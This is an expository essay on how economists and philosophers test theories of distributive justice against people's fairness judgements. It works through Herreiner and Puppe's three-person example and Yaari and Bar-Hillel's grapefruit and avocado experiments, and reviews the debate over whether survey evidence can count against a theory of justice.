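# Testing theories of distributive justice against people's judgements of fairness

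## What is being tested, and against what?

Distributive justice is the question of how people should share goods, money and burdens. Philosophers and economists have proposed competing rules. Utilitarians favour whatever yields the most total well-being. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society should arrange its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. In 1984 the economist Menahem Yaari and the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested such rules. They asked people which division of a shipment of grapefruit and avocados between two recipients with different needs would be just, and compared the answers with what the rules prescribe. Economists and computer scientists have run similar tests since.

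Every such test starts with a division problem, which consists of a set of goods, sometimes with money, and a few named people who value the goods differently. Examples in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) include heirs splitting an estate and an agency allotting housing to refugees. A division specifies who gets what, and each person's share is called their bundle.

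*Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three people have to share 5 units of money and three goods, A, B and C, that can't be divided. The numbers show what each good is worth to each person, in units of money.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
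| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Person 3 wants A or C and has almost no use for B. Each row deliberately adds up to 100. In a companion study, *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) explain that they gave the full set of goods the same value for everyone so that nobody starts out caring more than the others.

### Six criteria

Some notation makes the criteria exact. There are $n$ people, and $A_i$ is the bundle of person $i$ (unrelated to good A). $M$ is everything there is to share. $v_i$ gives the value person $i$ places on any bundle, which here is the sum of the values of its goods plus any money in it. A person's payoff is the value they place on their own bundle, $v_i(A_i)$.

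| Criterion | In words | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other available division makes someone better off and nobody worse off | No division $B$ has $v_i(B_i) \ge v_i(A_i)$ for all $i$ and $v_i(B_i) > v_i(A_i)$ for some $i$ |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own | $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$ for all $i$ and $j$ |
| Proportionality | Everyone gets at least an equal fraction of the whole, by their own values | $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(M)/n$ for all $i$ |
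| Utilitarian rule | The sum of payoffs is as large as possible | Maximise $v_1(A_1) + \dots + v_n(A_n)$ |
| Maximin rule | The worst-off person is as well off as possible | Maximise the smallest $v_i(A_i)$ |
| Most equal division | The gap between the highest and the lowest payoff is as small as possible | Minimise (largest $v_i(A_i)$ − smallest $v_i(A_i)$) |

A utilitarian judge gives each good to whoever values it most. In the example, person 3 gets both A and C, person 2 gets B, and the total is 140, including the money. Person 1 gets no goods and at most the 5 units of money. If everyone must receive exactly one good, the largest total is 135, with A going to person 1, B to person 2 and C to person 3. Who gets the money does not affect the total.

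A judge who follows the maximin rule also assigns the goods in that last way, but cares who gets the money. Without it the payoffs are 45, 40 and 45, so the 5 units go to person 2 and everyone ends at 45. Giving everyone at least 45 and someone more would take a total above 135, and the only way to reach such a total is to give person 3 two goods and leave person 1 with next to nothing. So no division does better for the worst-off person, and this one is Pareto optimal. It is also perfectly equal.

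In experiments where participants may throw goods away, equality alone can't distinguish giving everyone nothing from (45, 45, 45), because the gap between people is zero in both. Envy-freeness has the same weakness, because nobody envies an empty bundle. Researchers therefore usually test either criterion together with Pareto optimality, and some of the most informative problems are those in which the criterion conflicts with it.

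Proportionality is the easiest criterion to satisfy here. Each person values the whole lot, money included, at 105, so anyone with a payoff of 35 or more has a proportional share. When values are additive and everything is allocated, every envy-free division is proportional. If person $i$ values no bundle above their own, then the $n$ bundles that make up $M$ are together worth at most $n \cdot v_i(A_i)$ to them, so their own bundle is worth at least $v_i(M)/n$. A proportional division need not be envy-free, as the worked example below shows.

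### Foley's idea of envy

The utilitarian rule, the maximin rule and the most equal division all compare payoffs between people. Many economists doubt that such comparisons have a clear meaning, and nobody knows how to check the claim that one person would get more happiness from good A than another would. If person 3 measures value in units half as large, all of person 3's numbers double. The division with payoffs (45, 45, 45) becomes (45, 45, 90), and a utilitarian would give the money to person 3, whose gains now count double, even though only the scale has changed.

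Doubling all of one person's values does not affect whether a division is envy-free, because each person compares bundles using only their own values, and doubling them leaves that person's ranking of the bundles the same. Pareto optimality and proportionality are also unaffected, but Pareto optimality is not a test of fairness, because a division that gives one person everything can be Pareto optimal.

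The American economist Duncan Foley proposed the criterion in 1967. According to Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007), it was the first criterion of equity for concrete allocation problems that used only people's rankings. Heilmann and Wintein, in *No envy*, trace the idea back to a 1930 article by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who later credited conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest.

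Economists also liked envy-freeness because, when goods are divisible, like flour or land, it can be achieved without waste. Splitting every good equally always prevents envy, but it is often wasteful, since someone who hates avocados gets as many as someone who loves them. The waste can be removed without creating envy by giving everyone the same budget and letting them buy the bundles they like best at prices that clear the market. Nobody envies anybody, since each person could have bought anyone else's bundle and chose not to. Thomson shows that under standard assumptions about preferences this produces divisions that are both envy-free and Pareto optimal. He notes that economists in the early literature often used "fair" to mean exactly this combination.

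The guarantee can fail outside that setting. If two people both want one house and there is no money to compensate the loser, one of them will envy the other unless nobody gets the house. When people produce the goods and differ in productivity, there may be no division that is both envy-free and Pareto optimal.

Envy in Foley's sense means only that someone would gain by swapping bundles with another person. The term is confusing because in everyday speech envy is a resentful feeling about someone who is better off. Foley's envy involves no feeling, and the envied person need not be better off. Thomson mentions more neutral names, such as "permutation-proof", but keeps "envy" because the literature has settled on it.

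### The example, comparison by comparison

Herreiner and Puppe's example shows how much the two notions can differ. If A still goes to person 1, B to person 2 and C to person 3, the only remaining question is who gets the 5 units of money.

Give them to person 2 first. Each row below shows what one person thinks all three bundles are worth.

| | Bundle of person 1: A | Bundle of person 2: B and 5 units | Bundle of person 3: C |
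|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 40 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 45 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 10 | 45 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each person's payoff, which is 45 for all three. The rest of each row shows what that person would get from the other bundles. Person 1 would get 40 or 20 and person 2 would get 35 or 25, so neither envies anyone. Person 3 would get 50 from good A, and so envies person 1. The division is equal, Pareto optimal and proportional, but not envy-free.

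Now give the money to person 3.

| | Bundle of person 1: A | Bundle of person 2: B | Bundle of person 3: C and 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 35 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 50 |

The payoffs are 45, 40 and 50. Person 1 still prefers A, which they value at 45, to the other two shares, which they value at 35 and 25. Person 2 still prefers B, which they value at 40, to the others at 35 and 30. Person 3 now values C with the money at 50, the same as A, and so has no reason to swap. The division is envy-free, but if person 3 passed one unit of money to person 2, person 3's share would be worth 49 and they would envy person 1 again.

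So envy in the everyday sense and envy in Foley's sense identify different people. When the money goes to person 3, person 2 is the poorest, 10 units behind person 3, and might well resent it, but would lose by swapping. When the money goes to person 2, everyone is equally well off, but person 3 would still like to trade places with person 1. A judge who picks the first division is looking at the diagonal, and one who picks the second is probably looking at the rows.

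### Why money alone cannot separate them

Most laboratory studies of fairness have asked people to divide only money. Suppose three people split 135 units of money into shares of 45, 40 and 50. All three value each share at its face amount, so comparing your bundle with someone else's is the same as comparing your payoff with theirs. Whoever has less than another person also envies that person in Foley's sense, and the only envy-free division that uses up the money is an equal split. When people in such a study reject an unequal division, their choice fits a dislike of inequality and a dislike of envy equally well.

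Herreiner and Puppe broke the link by assigning values to the objects. They told each participant what each object was worth to every member of the group, gave different people different values for the same object, and paid participants according to the bundles they received. They concede that the objects are only tokens that the experimenter turns into cash at the end, so any envy in Foley's sense can last only until the payout. A participant might ignore the tokens and think only about the money.

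Two divisions can produce identical payoffs and still differ in envy. In one test problem with five goods and three people, two different divisions both pay 40, 52 and 52. Under the first, the person with 40 would value the other two bundles at 27 and 33. Under the second, that same person would value one of the other bundles at 55 and would want to swap. People who cared only about the final money would have no reason to favour either division, so if participants choose the envy-free one more often, something other than the payoffs is influencing their choice.

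Assigned values also assume away the problem that led economists to envy-freeness, which is how to compare different people's well-being. Everyone can see who takes home more cash, but equal amounts may not mean equal well-being. Herreiner and Puppe (2009), in *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, point out that the leading economic models of fairness assume comparability as soon as they add or subtract different people's money. An experiment can show whether people make such comparisons, but it can't show that the comparisons are sound.

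A careless design can also fail to separate criteria other than envy-freeness. In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, the economists Engelmann and Strobel imagine someone in the second of three positions who must choose between payoffs of (9, 8, 4) and (8, 8, 8). Choosing the second looks like a taste for equality. But that option also has the larger total, 24 against 21, and leaves the worst-off person better off, so the choice doesn't show which of these the person cared about. If the chooser can also pick (11, 10, 9), that option has the largest total, the highest minimum and the most for the chooser, so anyone who still takes (8, 8, 8) must care about equality itself.

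### Two meanings of "efficiency"

The original papers often use the word "efficiency", but not always with the same meaning. Thomson, like most theorists, uses it to mean Pareto optimality, as do Herreiner and Puppe. Engelmann and Strobel use it to mean the total payoff, and say in a footnote that they do not mean Pareto efficiency.

A division with the largest possible total is always Pareto optimal, because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the total. But many Pareto optimal divisions have smaller totals. In the three-person example, (45, 45, 45) is efficient in Thomson's sense, because it is Pareto optimal. It is not efficient in Engelmann and Strobel's sense, because its total of 135 is less than the 140 a judge could reach by giving two goods to person 3 and none to person 1. Someone who refuses that trade is declining to make person 1 much poorer for a slightly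 larger total, while someone who rejects a division that is not Pareto optimal is objecting to waste. A finding that "people care about efficiency" could mean that they want a larger total or that they object to waste, so this report always uses the terms "Pareto optimal" and "total payoff".

### Judges and stakeholders

It also matters who chooses the division. An impartial judge divides things among other people and gains nothing from the outcome. In Herreiner and Puppe's study, 267 students at the University of Bonn filled in a questionnaire of ten hypothetical problems (eight for the law students). In all but the last two problems, they were told to act as an impartial arbiter and pick the division they personally found fairest. In the last two, they took the part of one of the people concerned.

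A stakeholder's own payoff depends on the result. In Herreiner and Puppe's bargaining experiments, participants exchanged proposals and messages over networked computers and earned whatever their agreed division paid them. If they failed to agree before time ran out, they earned nothing for that round. Engelmann and Strobel's participants chose among fixed sets of payments to themselves and two other people. Hosseini and colleagues cast each participant as a pirate in a crew sharing treasure, and asked either whether the participant's own share was acceptable or whether they would like to swap it for someone else's.

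Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Judges who answer a questionnaire lose nothing by answering carelessly, as critics have long objected. Herreiner and Puppe reply that an arbiter is not supposed to profit from the decision. Stakeholders have reason to think carefully, but their views about fairness are hard to separate from their interests. In the three-person example, person 2 earns 5 units more from the equal division and person 3 earns 5 units more from the envy-free one. If person 2 argues for equality and person 3 argues against envy, we can't tell whether either is sincere. Only person 1, who gets 45 in both cases, has nothing to gain from either argument. Any of the three can also refuse to agree until time runs out, which leaves everyone with nothing, so the division they settle on depends partly on what each will accept.

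## Why should people's judgements count as evidence about justice?

Experiments can show which criterion people follow when they divide things, but not that they are right to follow it. A utilitarian might reasonably ask why the answers of a few hundred students should count against a theory of justice. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) addressed this question in *On Dividing Justly* before reporting any results. They described the study of justice as a cycle of four steps, the last of which uses people's judgements.

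### The four steps

The theorist starts by listing axioms, which are properties that any acceptable distribution rule ought to have. Symmetry is an example: who gets what should not depend on which person the problem names first. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ stand for whatever it is about two people that might justify unequal shares, $\omega$ for the goods, and $D(\theta_1, \theta_2, \omega)$ for the share of the person named first. Symmetry then requires

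$$D(\theta_1, \theta_2, \omega) + D(\theta_2, \theta_1, \omega) = \omega.$$

If the two people don't differ in any relevant way, the two terms on the left are equal and each person gets half. So anyone who accepts symmetry has also accepted that equals should get equal shares.

Next, the theorist checks whether any rule satisfies all the axioms at once. No rule can be both envy-free and Pareto optimal when two people want a single house, so the theorist has to drop one of these axioms or apply it to fewer problems.

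If some rules do pass, the theorist tries to find all of them. The mathematician John Nash did this for bargaining in 1950. He required symmetry and Pareto optimality, and also that the division stay the same if someone measures their utility in different units or if unchosen options are removed. Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the division with the largest product of the two people's gains over what each would have without an agreement.

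The last step is to work out what else the surviving rules do, because axioms that look harmless one by one can still lead to divisions that nobody would defend. Yaari and Bar-Hillel call this the question of tenability, and they proposed using the ethical judgements that people actually make as evidence. If a rule's divisions depart significantly from those that people judge to be just, the rule is untenable, and the theorist revises the axioms. The process stops when any further change would do more harm than good, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium.

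Yaari and Bar-Hillel thought that, ideally, only the judgements of disinterested people who had reflected calmly would count. They admitted that saying so gave little comfort, since what an ethical judgement is was itself a matter for study. They also accepted that at some point a theorist should keep a theory that conflicts with some judgements and reject the judgements instead. In 1984 they thought the field was very far from that point. But they did not explain how to recognise it, so a defender of an unpopular rule can always claim to have reached it.

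Yaari and Bar-Hillel also denied that their method made them intuitionists. Intuitionists believe that people can grasp some moral truths directly, without deriving them from anything else. The method requires only the weaker view that judgements carry some weight and that a theorist can overrule them. Rawls, however, used the word for theories that have several basic principles and no fixed way of ranking them. The denial is less convincing in that sense, because the one general conclusion they drew from their data was that a satisfactory theory would need a lot of detail and that sweeping solutions would probably fail.

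### What people think and what is right

In many past societies most free people accepted slavery, and they were wrong. A survey of them would have found broad support for it, even if many people had answered carefully. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), who review a large body of questionnaires and experiments on justice in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, agree that majority support does not make a view ethically acceptable. The case for using surveys as evidence about justice therefore cannot rest on the assumption that popular views are true.

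Defenders of survey evidence can avoid that inference in different ways. Some hold that justice does not depend on what anyone thinks, and that people's judgements are fallible evidence about it, like eyewitness reports of a car accident. Others hold that people's judgements, once corrected for error and bias, determine what justice is. The British political theorist David Miller, who has used survey evidence more systematically than most philosophers, often seems to hold this view. Baderin, Busen and colleagues debate it with him in *Who cares what the people think?* (2018).

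Alice Baderin argues that Miller faces a dilemma. If actual opinion determines justice, nobody can call slavery unjust in a society that approves of it, and questions on which people disagree have no answer. If only corrected opinion counts, Miller has to explain why the correction matters. Baderin borrows an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. People change the battery in a watch because they want it to match the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, it is hard to see why anyone should correct people's opinions about justice unless there is something for those opinions to get right.

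Miller replies that the philosopher reconstructs what people would believe if they thought their position through consistently. He doesn't expect everyone to accept the result, but he thinks they would have reason to if they want to be rational and the result makes sense of much of what they already believe. This explains why contradictions in public opinion matter, but a perfectly consistent supporter of slavery would pass this test of consistency.

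Miller also claims that people could not argue about justice unless they broadly agreed on how to use the word. So a philosopher who says that justice requires some reform has to show that the reasons for it are reasons of justice, rather than of kindness or economic efficiency. Surveys can help to settle this by showing how people use the word. That seems right, but two people can mean the same thing by "just" and still disagree about whether slavery is just, and surveys of usage can't settle which of them is right.

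The past acceptance of slavery is less of a problem for those who treat judgements as evidence, because evidence can be misleading. But they have to explain why judgements are good evidence. A witness's account can be checked against a camera recording, but there is no independent record of justice to check judgements against. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer has argued that many moral intuitions come from old religions and customs, and that theorists should not adjust their principles to fit them.

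I think the best reply to critics of surveys is that most theorists already rely on their own judgements about cases.

A philosopher might reject the utilitarian rule because, in the three-person example, it leaves person 1 with next to nothing so that person 3 can have two goods. This tests the rule against a judgement about a case. Singer refuses to test theories in this way, so he can consistently ignore surveys. Anyone who does test them this way has to decide whose judgements to use. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, defends survey evidence only for people who accept this kind of test. Yaari and Bar-Hillel don't say which view of justice they hold, but their willingness to overrule judgements fits better with treating judgements as evidence.

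### Whose judgements count?

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that only the author's and the reader's views mattered for the purposes of the book, and he did not propose to survey anyone. He also counted only considered judgements, which people make when they know the relevant facts, can concentrate, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's main respondents were university applicants who had five minutes at the end of an entrance exam.

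Baderin uses Rawls's own method to argue against this restriction. Judgements about cases are supposed to test principles, so they must not come from those principles. A philosopher who has defended a theory for years knows what it implies in each new case and has a stake in the outcome. Scientists deal with the same problem by having people who don't know the hypothesis classify their observations, and Baderin thinks the public can do this job for philosophers.

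Miller makes a similar complaint about what he calls the Armchair View, the idea that philosophers can work out what justice means from their own command of the language. Few philosophers give desert as much importance as the public does, and he suspects that many had already decided, on metaphysical grounds, that nobody is responsible enough to deserve anything. Their politics also differ from the public's. In US figures that Miller cites, 80 per cent of philosophers called themselves liberal and 5 per cent conservative, compared with 18 and 37 per cent of the public.

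The evidence that Baderin collects does not support the idea that philosophers judge cases better because they think harder about them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral problems to professional philosophers and to other people with similar education, and told half of them to reflect, consider both sides and wait before answering. Both groups' answers varied with the order and wording of the problems, and reflection did not reduce the effect. Specialists in ethics did no better. In Yaari and Bar-Hillel's study, 44 economists and graduate students who had several weeks to consider one problem answered it much as the applicants had. These results count against giving philosophers special authority, but they don't show that anyone's judgements are reliable. Some experimental philosophers have concluded that theorists should rely less on cases.

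Self-interest is easier to deal with. A majority may favour a rule because it benefits them, but researchers can ask impartial judges instead. Hosseini (2024), in *The Fairness Fair*, draws on the economist James Konow's work on self-serving bias to argue that researchers should compare the views of participants with those of bystanders. Miller likewise discounts beliefs that reflect a person's social position. Theorists have social positions too, and Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that a well-paid white male professor's intuitions may be strongly biased.

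Even impartial judgements can be distorted. Miller concedes that when people judge whether wages are fair, they may base their answer on the wages they see around them. A disinterested judge in a slave society might likewise approve of slavery because it is the custom there.

People also disagree, even when they have nothing at stake. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a 2020 experiment by Ingvild Almås and colleagues in which one of two workers received 6 dollars and the other nothing, purely by chance. Participants in Norway and the United States could redistribute the money. About 80 per cent of the Norwegians split it equally, compared with about 55 per cent of the Americans. Baderin advises starting from the majority's judgement and giving it less weight the more people disagree with it. That is sensible for a theorist who wants to avoid idiosyncratic views, but it gives no reason to prefer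 Norwegian majorities to American ones.

### Principles or cases?

What researchers ask about also matters. Miller looks for the general principles behind people's opinions, and is willing to set aside judgements about particular policies that conflict with them. Baderin doubts that opinions rest on such principles. Most people in Britain endorse equality of opportunity but dislike inheritance tax. In one British study, opponents of the tax said that it took money from people who had worked hard for it. When the interviewers pointed out that the heirs had not earned it, the opponents kept their view and looked for another reason, such as that the family as a whole deserved the money. They may have opposed the tax first and found principles to justify their opposition afterwards.

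Experiments on desert show a similar gap. Freiman and Nichols (2011), in *Is Desert in the Details?*, note that philosophers on both sides of the debate about desert appeal to common sense. Baderin reports that people in their experiments rejected the general principle that someone can deserve more because of lucky talents, but that participants who judged a concrete case, in which individuals differed only in natural talent, tended to say that the more talented one deserved more.

 

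Baderin's solution is for the public to supply judgements about cases and for the philosopher to propose principles and do the revising. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit had gone further in their book *Disadvantage* (2007), interviewing people and treating them as partners in building the theory. Baderin objects that few people hold worked-out principles, and that the interviews changed little in practice: Wolff and de-Shalit added one item, communicating in the local language, to their list of things a person needs to be able to do. Yaari and Bar-Hillel had already divided the work as Baderin recommends, asking people about cases involving fruit and inheritances rather than about utilitarianism.

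### Small cases and large institutions

People's judgements about how to divide fruit may have no bearing on how to run a society. Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, and wrote in 1974 that the maximin rule was not for small-scale situations, such as a doctor deciding how to treat patients. If he is right, surveys about dividing fruit are not evidence for or against the rule as he meant it.

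Asking people directly about institutions brings other problems. When a survey asks whether the government should reduce income differences, a utilitarian and a follower of Rawls can both say yes. The answers also depend on what people believe about the facts. Schokkaert and Tarroux cite a study by Andreas Kuhn in which East Germans seemed to want more redistribution than West Germans. Kuhn found no difference in how much inequality the two groups considered fair, but East Germans thought that existing wages were more unequal. Their greater support for redistribution therefore does not show that communism had shaped their values.

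A small invented case avoids this because the researcher fixes the facts. Its value as evidence about a theory depends on how much the theory claims to cover. Yaari and Bar-Hillel define a distribution rule as one that picks a division for every problem, so a single bad division counts against it. A theorist can avoid this test by restricting a rule to institutions, but must then explain why a principle that is right for millions of people is wrong for two.

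### What a survey can refute

Researchers in this field, which economists call empirical social choice, often don't claim that people's judgements refute a theory of justice. They give other reasons to study these judgements, which apply even if the public is wrong. Gaertner and Schokkaert argue in *Empirical Social Choice* (2012) that anyone who wants to apply a theory of justice in the real world needs to know what people think. In a democracy a policy needs public support, and Schokkaert and Tarroux add that even a reformer who thinks the majority is wrong has to know which opinions to change. Miller makes a philosophical version of this argument, that political philosophers should defend their recommendations with principles that connect to beliefs people already hold. Hosseini wants the designers of software that divides goods to use people's judgements when they choose between fairness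 criteria, a choice that researchers have largely left unexplored.

Surveys can also reveal considerations that theorists have missed. The book proposes testing single axioms, in a chapter also called *Empirical social choice*, because whole theories are too complicated to put to the public. Economists rarely question one such axiom, the transfer principle, under which moving money from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their positions, makes a distribution better. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that many respondents reject it, most often when the transfer leaves the very poorest person further behind everyone else. Respondents may think that isolation makes the poorest person worse off even if their income stays the same. Theorists can learn from this possibility without first deciding whether the respondents are right.

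Refuting a theory of justice with people's judgements takes further assumptions, as one of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's problems shows. Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they want only for a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. The utilitarian rule gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, for a total of 1,800 milligrams, but only 2 per cent of respondents chose that division as the most just. This refutes the claim that the utilitarian rule describes how people judge the problem. To refute the rule as a theory of justice, a critic also has to assume that milligrams measure utility, that the respondents' judgements were considered ones, and that such judgements count against a theory.

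A utilitarian can attack any of these assumptions, and the natural one to start with is the measure of utility, since the first milligrams may do more good than later ones. Suppose that an extra milligram is worth half as much to someone who already has twice as many. If Jones gets all 12 grapefruit, Jones has 1,200 milligrams and Smith has 600, so an extra milligram is worth half as much to Jones. But Jones gets twice as many milligrams from a grapefruit, so the rule still gives all 12 to Jones. The benefit would have to fall much faster for the utilitarian division to match the popular one, which gave each of them 800 milligrams. So this defence is weak here, and the utilitarian does better to argue that the respondents were mistaken. No survey can rule that out, but a utilitarian who argues this can no longer cite common sense as support when it agrees with the theory.

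Theories that claim to match public opinion are easier to refute. In Miller's theory, the right principle depends on the relationship between people, with need applying in close-knit groups and desert among people who cooperate only for mutual advantage. His reply to his critics describes a finding that did not fit the theory. When people divided rewards among recipients who had performed differently, they mostly followed desert, as he had predicted, but they also leaned towards equality. He responded by distinguishing equality as a principle from equality as a convenient default when nobody is sure who deserves what. An experiment could still test the theory with this distinction, because if equality is only a default, the pull towards it should fade once people know exactly what each recipient contributed.

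## How do people divide goods between two people with different needs?

The example of Jones, Smith and their vitamin comes from a series of short problems that Yaari and Bar-Hillel added to the Hebrew University's entrance examination between 1978 and 1980. Each person saw only one problem, so the answers to different problems came from different people, and nobody was trying to be consistent with an earlier answer.

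The applicants were mostly between 18 and 23, and about half were women. Only people who took the exam in Hebrew received a problem, so most were native-born Israelis, and more than half had done military service. The problem came without instructions, and many applicants probably thought it was part of the exam. That gave them a reason to try, but it may also have led them to look for a correct answer instead of asking themselves what was just. Yaari and Bar-Hillel raised this worry, and they put the same questions to lecture audiences, who had nothing at stake and gave similar answers. Two groups of economists and graduate students, one in Israel and one in the United States, answered the Jones and Smith problem almost exactly as the applicants did. But economists may be just as inclined as exam candidates to treat it as an arithmetic problem.

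The answer sheet listed five divisions and left room to write in another, but hardly anyone did. The list probably didn't discourage them, because when a different problem omitted the division most people wanted by mistake, a majority wrote it in. For each option, the sheet gave the number of fruits each man would get and the milligrams of vitamin he would get from them. This spared people the arithmetic, but it also drew attention to the comparison between Jones's and Smith's vitamin totals.

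The wording removes several complications. Both men know that a grapefruit gives Jones 100 milligrams and that any fruit gives Smith 50. Each always wants more of the vitamin. They can't trade afterwards, so Jones can't undo the division by swapping any avocados for grapefruit. The vitamin also gives the two men a common unit. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a chapter of his textbook on fair division, Hervé Moulin notes that the amount of a vitamin someone needs is largely an objective fact, whereas a taste for cake has no common scale. Rules that compare people's payoffs therefore face fewer objections here than in almost any other case.

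### What nine rules prescribe

Avocados are useless to Jones, so every Pareto optimal division gives all 12 to Smith. The only open question is how many grapefruit Jones gets. If he gets $g$ of them, the totals in milligrams are

$$\text{Jones: } 100g \qquad\qquad \text{Smith: } 50(12-g) + 50 \cdot 12 = 1200 - 50g.$$

Each grapefruit that goes to Jones instead of Smith adds 100 milligrams to Jones's total and takes 50 from Smith's, so the utilitarian rule gives Jones all 12. The maximin rule gives Jones 4 and Smith 8, which provides each of them with 400 milligrams. Under any other division, one of them would get less than that.

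Competitive equilibrium from equal split is the equal-budget market again. Each man starts with six of each fruit and trades at market prices. If grapefruit cost more than avocados, Smith would want only avocados, and Jones couldn't afford all the grapefruit. If grapefruit cost less, both men would want only grapefruit. So the prices have to be equal, and Jones swaps his six avocados for Smith's six grapefruit. Jones goes from 600 milligrams to 1,200 while Smith stays at 600, so Jones gets the whole gain from trade. Yaari and Bar-Hillel included this rule partly because the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had recently argued that a theory of justice should adopt it. In a large enough society, it is also the only rule under which no group of people ever envies another group of the same size.

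The other rules imitate a negotiation between Jones and Smith. The result of a negotiation depends on its starting point, which is what each person would have if it failed. Rawls had objected that theories of this kind lack a morally acceptable starting point. Yaari and Bar-Hillel tried three starting points and combined each with two formulas for the outcome. Nash's formula chooses the division with the largest product of the two gains. The other, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky developed from work by Howard Raiffa, gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could make.

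If the starting point is an equal split, each man has 600 milligrams to fall back on. The gains are $100g - 600$ for Jones and $600 - 50g$ for Smith, and their product is

$$5000\,(g-6)(12-g),$$

which is largest at $g = 9$. The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula gives the same answer. Jones could gain at most 600 and Smith at most 300, and with nine grapefruit for Jones each man gets half of that.

If both start from nothing, the two formulas give different answers. Nash's product is now $100g(1200 - 50g)$, which is largest when Jones gets all 12 grapefruit ($g = 12$). The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula gives each man the same fraction of the most he could get by taking everything. That maximum is 1,200 milligrams for both, so their totals must be equal, and Jones gets 8 grapefruit.

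At the third starting point, each man keeps whatever is of no use to the other. Smith begins with all the avocados and Jones with nothing, and they bargain only over the grapefruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel call this approach bargaining over the strong Pareto set. With either formula, each man gets six grapefruit.

The last column of the table shows what each rule prescribes if Smith gets only 20 milligrams from a fruit instead of 50.

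| Rule | Jones's grapefruit, Smith at 50 mg | Vitamin for Jones and Smith | Jones's grapefruit, Smith at 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 12 | 1,200 and 600 | 12 |
| Competitive equilibrium from equal split | 12 | 1,200 and 600 | 12 |
| Bargaining from zero, Nash | 12 | 1,200 and 600 | 12 |
| Bargaining from equal split, both formulas | 9 | 900 and 750 | 9 |
| Bargaining from zero, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 8 | 800 and 800 | 8 |
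| Bargaining over the strong Pareto set, both formulas | 6 | 600 and 900 | 6 |
| Maximin | 8 | 800 and 800 | 4 |

### Changing one number

Of the 163 people who received the 50 milligram problem, 82 per cent chose to give Jones 8 grapefruit. Some were asked how they would divide the fruit, and others how Jones and Smith would divide it if both wanted a just result. The difference between the two groups' answers was negligible.

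That result counts heavily against the rules that give Jones 12, 9 or 6 grapefruit, but both the maximin rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula give him 8. To separate them, Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed only Smith's rate, lowering it to 20 milligrams per fruit. If Jones gets $g$ grapefruit, Smith's total is now $480 - 20g$. The two men are equal when Jones gets 4 grapefruit, which gives each of them 400 milligrams. Of the rules on the list, only maximin changes its division when Smith's rate falls.

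These four rules give the same division as before, but for different reasons. Lowering Smith's rate multiplies all his possible gains by 0.4. In Nash's formula, that shrinks every product by the same factor, so the same division still gives the largest product. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula, it shrinks both Smith's gain and the largest gain he could have made, so the fraction stays the same. A market division depends only on how people rank bundles, and Smith's ranking hasn't changed. The utilitarian rule does take Smith's rate into account, but Jones was already getting all the grapefruit because he got more out of each one, and his advantage is now larger. If Smith's rate had risen above 100 instead, the utilitarian rule would have given him all the fruit.

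The maximin rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula agreed at 50 milligrams only by coincidence. Either man could have got 1,200 milligrams by taking everything, and the formula gives each of them two-thirds of his maximum. At 20 milligrams Smith's maximum is only 480, so he gets 320, while Jones keeps his 800. The formula gives less to someone whose body absorbs less, because the most he could get is smaller. Moulin shows the same feature in an example based on the 1984 study. Ann and Bob share ten grams of vitamin X and ten of vitamin Y, and both turn a gram of either into one unit of a compound they need, so each should end up with ten units. Then tests show that Bob gets only half a unit from a gram of Y. They could still have ten units each if Bob took all the X and Ann all the Y. But the most Bob could get has fallen from 20 units to 15, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula gives Ann 11.4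 units and Bob 8.6. Moulin does not find that appealing when the numbers stand for needs.

Of the 146 people who received the 20 milligram problem, 82 per cent gave Jones 4 grapefruit. This is the more striking result, because Jones gets half of what the other group gave him although nothing about him has changed. Moulin proves that both bargaining formulas guarantee each person at least half of the largest gain he could have made. For Jones, that amounts to at least 6 grapefruit from any of the three starting points, however badly Smith absorbs the vitamin. So no bargaining rule on the list could have produced the popular answer.

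### Maximin, equality or need?

Such answers don't show that people were thinking about the worst-off person, because in these problems the maximin division also gives both men the same amount of vitamin without wasting any fruit. Someone who cares only about how much vitamin the worse-off man gets will therefore choose the same division as someone who dislikes any gap between the two men. The maximin and equal divisions coincide in any two-person problem where goods can be moved gradually from one person to the other until both are equally well off.

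The answers to the 50 milligram problem show that few respondents cared only about equality. Giving each man six of each fruit would also have been equal, at 600 milligrams each, but only 8 per cent chose it. Almost everyone who wanted equal totals wanted the highest equal totals, and so shared the objection to waste that Pareto optimality expresses.

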